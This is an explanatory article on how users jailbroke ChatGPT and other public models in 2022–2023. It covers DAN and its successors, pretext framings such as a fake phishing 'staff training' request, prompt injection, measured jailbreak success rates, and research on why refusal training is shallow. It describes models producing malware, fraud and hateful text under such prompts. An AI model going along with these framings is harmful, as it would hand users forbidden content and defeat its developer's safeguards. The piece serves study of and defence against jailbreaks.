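# How users got past the rules of public AI models in 2022 and 2023, and the malware, phishing and disinformation that resulted

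## What rules did public AI models have, and what counts as getting past them?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing so that it can estimate how likely each possible word, or fragment of a word, is to come next in a passage. It picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The text a user types in is the prompt. A chatbot works from the whole conversation so far, so an early message affects later answers. Image generators also take a prompt, usually a sentence describing a picture, and return an image.

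OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on November 30, 2022. Within a week users were swapping ways to make it write things that OpenAI's rules forbade. Over the following year, its output included malware (software built to damage or spy on computers), phishing (messages that imitate a trusted sender to get passwords or money) and disinformation (falsehoods spread on purpose). The cases differed in whether there was a safeguard to get past and in what happened to the output, though news reports tended to treat them all as one story about a chatbot with broken safeguards.

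### The rules and the layers that enforced them

OpenAI had rules against malware, phishing and disinformation a year before it released ChatGPT. When OpenAI (2021) opened its earlier language model GPT-3 to developers without a waitlist, it listed nine kinds of content that users must not knowingly generate: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. Deception included fraud and disinformation. Malware included ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and keyloggers, which record what someone types.

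A list like this is a usage policy, the provider's published account of what its model may not be used for. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), such policies name the forbidden kinds of output and allow the developer to punish users who generate them, for example by limiting their queries or closing their accounts. The lists are broad. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), dated February 15, banned malware and fraud, but also political campaigning, dating apps and tailored financial advice from a model without a qualified person checking it. A "forbidden answer" in a study or a news story could therefore be anything from a virus to unreviewed financial advice. The 2023 list had no entry for defeating the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bans both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", so a hobbyist who tries out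 a workaround now breaks a rule whatever the model answers.

A published policy needs technical measures, called safeguards, to enforce it. In late 2022, OpenAI had several, which acted at different points.

One safeguard was trained into the model itself. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which pushes a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scores answers roughly as the trainers would. It then adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its answers scored higher. One result was that ChatGPT refused some requests. The programmer Simon Willison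 (2022), in *A new AI game*, asked it for ideas for crimes and got an apology, a reminder that crime is illegal and a suggestion to talk to a friend or a professional. ChatGPT refused because training had made a refusal the likely continuation of a request like his, not because a line of code required one, so different wording could make another answer more likely. OpenAI partly acknowledged this on launch day, when it warned that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions.

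OpenAI's Moderation tool, whose improved version SiliconANGLE (2022) covered on August 10, is a filter separate from the model that flags text that looks forbidden. Providers can run such a filter on the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* lists the categories the tool checked as sexual, hateful and violent content, and the promotion of self-harm. It does not list malware or fraud, though the policy banned both. Going by OpenAI's public description, the model's own refusal was therefore the main automatic obstacle to a user getting a phishing email from the model.

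The last layer dealt with users and their accounts. Semafor's *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old school moderation techniques* reported in December 2022, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI used both internal and external people to monitor content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, said the company had caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 and stopped them. Bans seem to have been the exception for ordinary chatbot users, however. A later OpenAI help page, *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, describes a warning or a blocked response as the usual consequence and a ban as a response to "egregious behavior".

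Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register the applications they built on its models. It dropped that requirement on November 9, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring of their use for violations.

### The releases, 2020 to 2023

The first outside users of GPT-3 reached it through an API, which lets a developer's own program send text to the model and receive the answer. The public had little direct contact with it. Later releases reached more people, and two of them also made the model itself available.

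| Date | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 interface (OpenAI) | Selected developers and researchers |
| November 18, 2021 | GPT-3 without a waitlist | Any developer in a supported country |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2, an image generator (OpenAI) | Invited users; open sign-up from September |
| July 2022 | Midjourney, an image generator, in open beta | Anyone, through the chat service Discord |
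| August 22, 2022 | Stable Diffusion, an image generator (Stability AI) | Anyone, as a download |
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Anyone in a supported country, free |
| February 7, 2023 | Bing Chat (Microsoft) | A limited preview with a waitlist |
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Paying ChatGPT subscribers; developers by waitlist |
| March 21, 2023 | Bard (Google) | A waitlist in the US and UK |
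| July 18, 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Anyone who accepted Meta's license, as a download |

Most of these models ran on the company's own computers, so the company could see who was using a workaround and could retrain the model or tighten a filter within a week of the workaround becoming popular. Stability AI and Meta gave up that control when they published their models' parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine a model's output.

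### Four things under one name

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows the typical pattern, in which a model refuses a dangerous question asked plainly but answers it in detail when the user adds the jailbreak text. Willison had already seen people using the word by December 4, 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a range of forbidden requests instead of just one kind. Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that the model answers when a jailbreak is in use. Companies also pay people to try to jailbreak a model before its release. They call this red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail.

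Prompt injection, by contrast, can harm the user. For example, a stranger might email someone whose assistant reads and summarizes their inbox. A hidden line in the email tells the assistant to forward private messages elsewhere, and it does. The user asked for nothing improper, and the output may contain nothing offensive. The attack works because the model receives trusted instructions and the stranger's text as one stream and follows the stranger's instructions. Willison, who coined the term in September 2022, modeled it on SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile text typed into a form runs as a database command. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if it joins trusted and untrusted text.

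Many people ignored the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection. Shen and colleagues themselves list prompt injection among the strategies that jailbreak prompts use, and Willison (2024) was still objecting to the confusion more than a year later. Recent papers mostly agree with him. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that in a jailbreak the attacker is typically the user, who controls the input directly. *SoK* (2026) accepts some overlap, since the same wording tricks appear in both, but maintains that an injection requires someone else's instructions to override. Most of the notorious cases of 2022 and 2023 were jailbreaks in which the user knowingly took part.

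In some cases, the user asked for something that no rule forbade. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report (a published account of malicious users whom a provider or agency has detected), describes a group that wanted help with browser extensions, a sample privacy policy for an app store and the debugging of cryptocurrency software. Honest programmers ask for these things every day, so a safeguard that judges one request at a time has no reason to refuse them. Calling the result a bypass wrongly suggests that a better filter could have stopped it.

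It is still hard to tell a disguised request from an innocent one. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after learning of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone until July 1. Researchers had given the model code with security flaws in it. According to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 declined to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then turned the repairs into test scripts by hand. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded a possible but narrow jailbreak. Two weeks after the order, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity as contested. Specialists who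 had the report could not settle the question, so a newspaper reader in 2023 with only a screenshot had little chance of judging a similar case.

Users of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, may have nothing to bypass. Stability AI and Meta both listed forbidden uses in their licenses, but they could not monitor copies running on other people's computers, and had no user accounts to close. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests before publishing it, but anyone who downloads it can train the refusals out again. Some models refused very little to begin with. When Shen and colleagues asked Dolly, an early open model that permitted commercial use, forbidden questions without any jailbreak, it answered 85.7% of the time on average. The questions came from OpenAI's policy, which never applied to Dolly's users, and included requests for legal opinions and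 help with political lobbying as well as requests for malware. Still, the result shows that someone refused by one chatbot could sometimes get the forbidden answer from another model just by asking.

### How far a case went

Knowing how someone got an answer leaves open what the answer was good for. Four steps separate a screenshot from a harm that the model made worse:

1. The model answered.
2. The output worked: the malware ran, the email fooled a reader, the false article convinced someone.
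3. Someone used it against a victim.
4. It did more harm than existing tools would have done.

Each step needs its own evidence. A screenshot is enough for step one. An attack success rate, however high, is also evidence only for step one, because it counts answers. Step two requires a test, and step three requires an incident, which usually comes to light through a victim, a court case or a threat report. The steps also apply to open-weight models and innocent-looking requests, and a case can reach step three without anyone having written a jailbreak.

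Suppose that in January 2023 a reporter asks ChatGPT for an email from an invented bank, warning customers that their accounts will close unless they confirm their passwords. ChatGPT refuses. The reporter then says the email is for a staff training course, and ChatGPT writes a fluent message with a gap for the link. The newspaper prints it. Getting the message is only the first step, and it is arguable whether even that counts as getting past the rules, since companies do send imitation phishing emails to train their staff, and a real trainer who made the same request would be defrauding nobody.

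Nobody has sent the email or lost a password to it, so it is not known whether a spam filter would stop it or a customer would believe it. A criminal who copied the text from the newspaper would still need a list of addresses, a convincing copy of the bank's website and a way to move the money, none of which the chatbot supplied. He could also have reused one of the many phishing emails in his own inbox instead.

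Step four tests that last possibility. It measures what is usually called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools and information available. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which scores uplift first. If the uplift is zero, the scoring stops. Otherwise, the scale also scores how many different tasks the jailbreak works on, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. By the standard of uplift, the Fable 5 affair looks small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. This is the right comparison to make, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

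Uplift also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, assuming no other tool could, would be rated serious, but one that finds it today would rate zero because every security scanner already detects it.

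## Who got past the rules, and how did the workarounds spread?

By the evening of November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, people on Twitter had several ways to get answers that it refused when they asked plainly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their screenshots in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022). Most of the methods involved a pretense, such as presenting the request as part of a play or as a test of the filters. Mowshowitz saw signs that OpenAI was already tightening the safeguards, but he thought the effort was futile. He argued that training a model to withhold an ability does not remove the ability, so someone will find a way to use it.

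### DAN and its successors

The most famous jailbreak came from a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who gave reporters only his first name, Walker. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he began testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it. He got the idea from a Reddit forum where users were making the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". Walker asked it to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character free of OpenAI's rules. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that the work took about an hour and a half. Others on the forum were trying to create "evil" versions of ChatGPT, but Walker told Getahun that he meant his to be neutral.

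He posted the prompt in December 2022 under the title "DAN is my new friend", and it rose to the top of the forum. As DAN, ChatGPT blamed the CIA for killing President Kennedy, said it wanted to become a real person and called its thoughts on Hitler "complex and multifaceted". Much of this was opinion or invention that ChatGPT would normally have refused to give.

Within days, some users found that the DAN prompt had stopped working for them. They reworded it until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. On February 4, 2023, a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a game in which the character lost points for refusing and would "die" at zero. The threat was empty, but many users reported that it worked, and this version went viral. DAN 6.0 and a shorter prompt called SAM followed on February 7, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT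 to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. When Vice's reporters tried DAN that week, ChatGPT took on the role but still refused their requests.

Users assumed that OpenAI was patching each version of DAN, and they may well have been right. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating the model weekly. But OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, and ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, so some versions that seemed to have been patched may have failed by chance.

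The same thing happened faster when OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. The security firm Adversa AI says it had a jailbreak within two hours. Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, had another in under two days, which he described to Vice for *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*. Reporters who reran his prompts a week after receiving them got milder answers, including advice on recovering from pill addiction instead of advice on overdosing. One answer still began by calling atheists immoral, but ended with an appeal for tolerance.

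GPT-4 blocked many older jailbreaks. Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington who collected jailbreaks, told VentureBeat that fewer than a tenth of those he had cataloged for earlier models worked on it. He also thought OpenAI was usually slow to fix a particular jailbreak. In his experience, most stopped working when the company trained the model further or replaced it.

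### The people and their reasons

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were deliberately provoking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. Their employers included Microsoft, Google and a cannabis farm. One interviewee guessed that the whole scene was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter". Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or enjoyment ("Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!"). Some liked the attention, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Many also worried that these systems might do harm if nobody tested them openly, and one wanted people to understand that a clever opponent could break them immediately.

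The researchers concluded that the activity was non-malicious, but their method made that conclusion likely. They recruited the people who posted most openly and asked each of them to suggest others, and they concede that nobody was likely to admit a crime to an interviewer. The study is good evidence about the people who published jailbreaks in the first two months, but it provides little evidence about those who copied them.

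Reddit users had much the same motives, with more rivalry. SessionGloomy told Getahun that DAN 5.0 was "a fun task" and a way to see how popular it would be compared with other people's versions. Others thought the filters went too far. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, accepted that OpenAI should have filters but found them "too restrictive", and Walker thought they blocked things that nobody needed to block. DAN 6.0's creator told Vice that he wanted to expose ChatGPT's "sociopolitical biases". Vice wrote that what he called bias was the result of training the chatbot not to promote hatred and conspiracy theories.

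Some complaints about strictness were fair. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Rachel Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that he needed a jailbreak to get ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. A jailbreak for a sports prediction gets past a safeguard in the same technical sense as one for malware, so a count of jailbreaks includes both.

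Journalists and commentators tried workarounds mainly to find out how easy they were. Writers at Lawfare, a website about law and national security, got ChatGPT to produce bigoted text without much difficulty. They argued that people who enjoy or profit from hate speech would try the same thing, so the public should know how well ChatGPT's safeguards prevent it.

Security companies also used jailbreaks as advertising. In April 2023, Adversa AI, security researcher Alex Polyakov's firm, published a prompt that it said worked on GPT-4, Bard, Bing and Anthropic's Claude. In its article, *Universal LLM Jailbreak*, the firm admits that people can find its sample answers, about stealing a car or making drugs, elsewhere online. It wanted to warn businesses that trusted the model companies too readily, and it predicted that criminals would put such "toy" examples to real use once businesses gave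 the models real work. The article ends by offering the firm's services.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that academics who study how to make models fail often trace their interest to the jailbroken conversations that users were sharing online.

Albert did more than most to organize jailbreaks. Early in 2023 he opened Jailbreak Chat, a website where people could submit jailbreaks, try others and vote on how well they worked. He compared a successful jailbreak to a video game, "like you just unlocked that next level". Newcomers could copy a prompt near the top of the site's list, so they didn't need to spend the hour and a half that Walker had.

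### A year of jailbreaks, counted

Shen and colleagues, whose *Do Anything Now* study supplied the earlier figures for Dolly, made the largest collection from this period. They gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat service Discord, on three prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these, from 803 accounts, as jailbreaks, mostly because the people sharing them had labeled them that way.

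Shen and colleagues found that most of the accounts, 632 of 803, shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and reposting theirs for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active, on Discord, shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts to GPT-4 and Bard.

The researchers grouped the prompts by similar wording into 131 families, most with fewer than nine prompts. A typical small family came from two accounts and disappeared after about six weeks. The few large families lasted for months, as people copied a prompt that worked, altered it and posted it on other sites. DAN and its close variants were the earliest and most widely spread family, and new variants stopped appearing after October 2023.

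Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, and in some months all of them. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. The largest website, FlowGPT, accounted for 405 of the 1,405 jailbreaks. Its users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model, so that visitors could start chatting without pasting in anything. People increasingly used Reddit and Discord to advertise these packages.

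Some Discord users instead asked other members not to repost their prompts in public, apparently to keep the prompts from being noticed. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

The collection has gaps, particularly at the start. It does not cover Twitter directly, although the release-day jailbreaks appeared there, and its earliest DAN prompt dates from January 8, 2023, weeks after Walker's post. The 1,405 prompts are therefore a minimum for what people shared in public, and nobody knows how many more circulated in private. The shift to websites was in where people uploaded prompts, and readers may not have moved with them. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and kept growing for another two years.

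### How often the jailbreaks worked

Shen and colleagues then tested 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 largest families. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's policy restricted. They put every question to each of six models five times with every jailbreak, which produced 107,250 answers per model. They also asked the questions without a jailbreak for comparison. The results below are for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT.

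| Topic | Answered when asked plainly | Answered with a jailbreak, on average | Answered with the best jailbreak for the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, including spam and disinformation | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | 99.3% |
| Health advice | 60.0% | 61.6% | 99.3% |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% | 99.3% |
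| Legal advice | 78.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

Across all six models, the jailbreaks had their highest success rates on political lobbying (85.5%), legal advice (79.4%) and pornography (76.1%). Most of the models answered most questions on these topics even without a jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues' description of them as the most vulnerable topics is only partly true. On political lobbying, a jailbreak made ChatGPT less likely to answer. Some prompts gave it a character with other interests, and one such character refused a request for campaign emails because its "sole purpose" was "satisfying men's desires".

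ChatGPT normally refused questions about fraud, answering only about one in 150 when asked plainly. It answered nearly two in three when the prompt included an ordinary jailbreak copied from the internet.

Five of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 68.5% on both models, which is hard to reconcile with Albert's report that fewer than a tenth of the old ones still worked. This may be partly because Albert tested his whole catalog, while Shen and colleagues drew on the most successful families, including prompts written after GPT-4 came out. They also counted questions that GPT-4 would have answered without a jailbreak. Even so, jailbreaks raised the share of malware questions GPT-4 answered from 7.3% to 56.8%, so it was clearly less resistant than Albert's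 figure suggests.

OpenAI's updates made almost no difference to how often jailbreaks worked until late in the year. The average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 68.5% for the March version, 67.1% for the June version and 10.3% for the November 6 version. The success rate of the best of the 55 prompts fell from almost 100% to 47.7% in the November version. The model still answered the same questions as often as before when they were asked without a jailbreak.

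A further test suggested why. When the researchers attached one of the defeated jailbreaks to a harmless question, such as the sum of one and one, the November model refused that too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak's text, whatever the user went on to ask. Consistent with this, changing a tenth of the words brought the best prompt's success rate back up to 85.7%. Three prompts from outside the large families still succeeded more than 80% of the time without any changes. The update would have stopped a casual user who pasted in a popular old jailbreak, but probably not one willing to make a few attempts.

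Separate filters helped less. OpenAI's Moderation tool lowered the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points, a filter from the company Together by 3.0, and one from Nvidia by 1.9. OpenAI's tool did much better against the single strongest prompt, lowering its success rate by 43.1 points. Its effect also varied by topic. It lowered the success rate by 19.2 points for physical harm and 14.8 for hate speech, but by only 4.9 each for malware and fraud, which its published categories leave out.

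### What counted as success

All these percentages depend on what Shen and colleagues counted as an answer. If the question was how to build something, the reply had to give actual steps. Refusals and general descriptions did not count. Because there were so many replies, the researchers used a language model, ChatGLM, to judge whether each one answered the question. On 400 replies that they also graded by hand, its grades matched theirs 89.8% of the time. About one in eleven of the replies it marked as successes was actually a failure. ChatGLM was also one of the six models tested, so it graded its own answers.

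These errors are too small to change the overall findings. A more serious problem is that Shen and colleagues did not run the malware or verify the instructions. They write that their standard ensures that the successes are "indeed capable of causing harm", but it counts a confident, detailed, useless reply the same as one that works. Useless replies were probably common, because many of the jailbreaks, including some in the DAN family, ordered ChatGPT to make something up if it did not know the answer. Such prompts are almost certain to score well on a test that only checks whether the model answered.

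### The dispute over publishing

Albert defended publishing jailbreaks by telling VentureBeat that a thousand people trying to break a model will find more faults than ten researchers in a laboratory, and that it is better to find them while the models are weak. His other reason was political. He worried less about GPT-4 giving someone bad hacking instructions than about a few companies deciding in private what later models would value, and he wanted the public to start arguing about it.

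OpenAI partly agreed. Greg Brockman, its president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. He added that it was considering a bounty program to pay people who reported faults, which Kumar had also called for. A spokesperson told Rachel Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models but might warn, suspend or ban those who kept asking for forbidden content.

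The argument against publishing jailbreaks is that people can copy one without the skill and patience it takes to find one. Few of the people involved seem to have heard this objection. Only one of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed mentioned any criticism, which was that publicizing jailbreaks was turning them into a craze. Later figures give the objection some support. One prompt that almost always worked stayed online for eight months, a long time for a fault to remain open if the purpose of publishing it was to get it fixed. Jailbreaks also spread to criminal forums.

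Secrecy would not obviously have been better, because OpenAI was less likely to block a prompt it had not seen. The Discord users who asked others not to repost their prompts wanted to keep them working. It matters who hears about a jailbreak first. Computer security researchers usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the fault, and then publish.

Academics who studied jailbreaks mostly told the AI companies about them before making them public. In July 2023, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety announced a way to generate almost unlimited jailbreaks automatically. Cade Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that the team had told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic earlier that week. The researchers published some of their examples and withheld others. The companies could block those particular examples, but the researchers knew of no way to block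 all attacks of that kind, so a longer delay might not have achieved much. A team in Singapore also told the chatbot companies about its jailbreaks before presenting them at a conference, according to Digital Trends' *Researchers just unlocked ChatGPT* (2024).

Companies did not always respond to private reports. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT, but only one developer, LMSYS, had acknowledged them by the time they submitted their paper. They then released the full collection of jailbreaks for other researchers to use. In early 2023, OpenAI accepted reports of faults but did not pay for them, while a good post on Reddit or Twitter could reach thousands of people.

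The two sides were often arguing about different things. Albert's arguments support telling the public that a model's safeguards fail, how often and on what subjects. They give much less support to printing a working prompt, since the company can get that privately and the public debate does not need it. Adversa AI said that it did not want to release an "easy-to-use" weapon, but printed its prompt in the same article. Still, printing a prompt lets outsiders check the claim and makes it harder for the company to ignore. That was a reasonable argument in early 2023, when the answers were mostly things that a search engine would also have turned up. It gets weaker as models become able to help with things that a search engine cannot.

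The websites that hosted the prompts eventually acted against jailbreaking. In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which then had more than 229,000 users (PiunikaWeb, 2025). X, formerly Twitter, changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from January 15, 2026. Many of the subreddit's users moved to Discord, and some took their prompts to platforms that no single company controls.

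## Why could a reworded request get past the rules?

Jailbreaks exploited a weakness in the models themselves, which Reddit and X could not fix by removing posts that shared them. A model learns to write phishing emails and political lies in the first stage of its training, when it is trained to continue text of every kind. Refusal training comes later and covers a much narrower range of text. Recent research supports Mowshowitz's argument that refusal training leaves the ability in place. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as making the model more likely to give refusals it could already produce, an effect that is unlikely to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of request.

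That makes jailbreaks possible, but it doesn't explain why a student could write one in an hour and a half.

### Two faults in the training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes in *Jailbroken*, the first of which they called "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to produce plausible text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a user can write a request that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very odd at that point in the conversation. Training has discouraged both, so the chatbot sometimes complies. DAN fits this account because it gave ChatGPT a dense set of instructions for playing a character, and chatbots are built mainly to follow instructions.

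The conflict comes partly from the training method. OpenAI based GPT-4's training on the method it had used for InstructGPT, an earlier model. It trained InstructGPT to maximize a score that included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The original model had never learned to refuse requests, so OpenAI had to balance safety against staying close to that model.

The second cause is "mismatched generalization". A model learns language from text that is far larger in volume and more varied than the examples that teach it to refuse. It can therefore understand and follow instructions in forms that those examples never covered, but it may not refuse harmful requests in those forms.

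Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design jailbreaks and tested them, alongside some popular ones, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They began with 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own red-teaming. GPT-4 answered one of these when asked plainly, and Claude answered none. For each request, at least one of 28 jailbreaks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude. The researchers then tried the three best jailbreaks on 317 new requests that both models had refused. At least one of the three worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

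These figures are for someone who keeps trying, so they are higher than the success rate of a typical prompt copied from a forum. They also count any answer on the right topic as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

The researchers also had some evidence for the causes. They rewrote two of their jailbreaks, keeping the general form but removing the part meant to create a conflict. On GPT-4, the success rate fell from 25% to zero for one and from 22% to 6% for the other. But they could not inspect either company's training data, and they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. The case for mismatched generalization depends especially on guesses about what the refusal examples left out.

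Their results for Claude v1.3 show why training a model against known jailbreaks did not solve the problem. Claude refused every role-playing jailbreak they tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. But it also refused a harmless question presented in the same way, and other jailbreak methods still worked. In tests by Shen and colleagues, OpenAI's November 2023 update had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

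A bigger model was not automatically safer. GPT-4 answered some disguised requests that GPT-3.5 could not understand. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simpler filter will miss meanings that the model can work out. Researchers still use Wei and colleagues' two categories. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, sorts jailbreaks by which of the two faults they exploit.

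### How a small probability can grow

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) tried to prove that poor training was not the only cause of the problem. Their main theorem is that if training leaves an unwanted behavior any probability at all, some prompt can raise that probability until the behavior dominates the model's output.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

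P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone types anything. A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If the prompt contains text that P₋ would be much more likely to produce than P₊, the weight shifts towards P₋, and the model's next sentence probably comes from there. A number β measures how different the two sources are. Each well-chosen sentence multiplies the odds in favor of the bad source by about e^β. The theorem guarantees a successful prompt of this many sentences:

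(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

The remaining symbol, ε, is how closely the model's behavior must match that of the bad source.

Suppose the bad source starts with a weight of one in a billion and β is 5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Each sentence in the prompt then multiplies the odds of bad behavior by about 148. After four sentences the odds are roughly one to two, and after five they are 72 to one in favor of bad behavior. If the behavior started out a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need fewer than two extra sentences. Training that makes bad behavior extremely rare in normal use may therefore give little protection against someone trying to produce it.

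The theorem assumes that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, that every sentence has a true score for how good or bad it is, and that the bad source keeps behaving badly after any prompt. The result follows largely from the last assumption, because once a part of the model is certain to misbehave, the prompt only has to increase that part's influence. Wolf and colleagues offer some evidence that Llama's internal representations separate in roughly this way, but they leave open whether real models are such mixtures.

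The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists. The proof builds that prompt from text drawn from the bad source, which nobody can isolate in a real model, so an ordinary user couldn't follow the same method. As a substitute, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly, and a few sentences of its output were enough to make the normal version behave badly too. That experiment tested attitudes, such as being disagreeable or hostile to immigration, and the theorem covers only the model's next sentence. Neither implies that a prompt could make ChatGPT write a long program that works.

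### The first words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal training mostly affects the first few words, or word fragments, of an answer.

Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to small versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with and without refusal training. Llama 2 with refusal training began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without this training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers inserted a brief apology and refusal at the start of its answers, the figure fell to 2.1%, because it had learned from ordinary text how a refusal usually continues.

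The trained model almost never gave a harmful answer by itself, but when the researchers supplied the first five fragments of one, it continued the harmful answer 42.1% of the time. This helps explain how the aims that Wei and colleagues describe compete. If a jailbreak gets the model past the point where it would normally refuse, its training to write coherent text favors continuing the answer.

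Qi and colleagues think refusal training has this effect because of the examples it uses. People who write example answers do not start giving dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal partway through. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful answer that later stages of training could penalize.

Two later papers offer more mechanical explanations of why safety training affects the first words of a refusal more than the rest, and both could be right. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that after "I cannot", the original model already gives a high probability to the rest of the refusal, so training finds few errors to correct there. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early words get stronger corrections with any of the usual training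 methods because they influence everything that follows.

Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. The retrained model continued from the five harmful fragments only 2.8% of the time and was nearly as good at ordinary tasks as before. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th fragments. Yet in October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described safety training in current models as shallow.

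Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the whole problem. At every point in an answer, a model tends to continue what it is already doing, so they think it must learn to stop a harmful passage wherever one begins.

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, whose internals researchers can examine. The original ChatGPT probably had the same weakness, since OpenAI trained it in a similar way, but outsiders could not confirm this without access to its internals.

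### Recognizing harm without refusing

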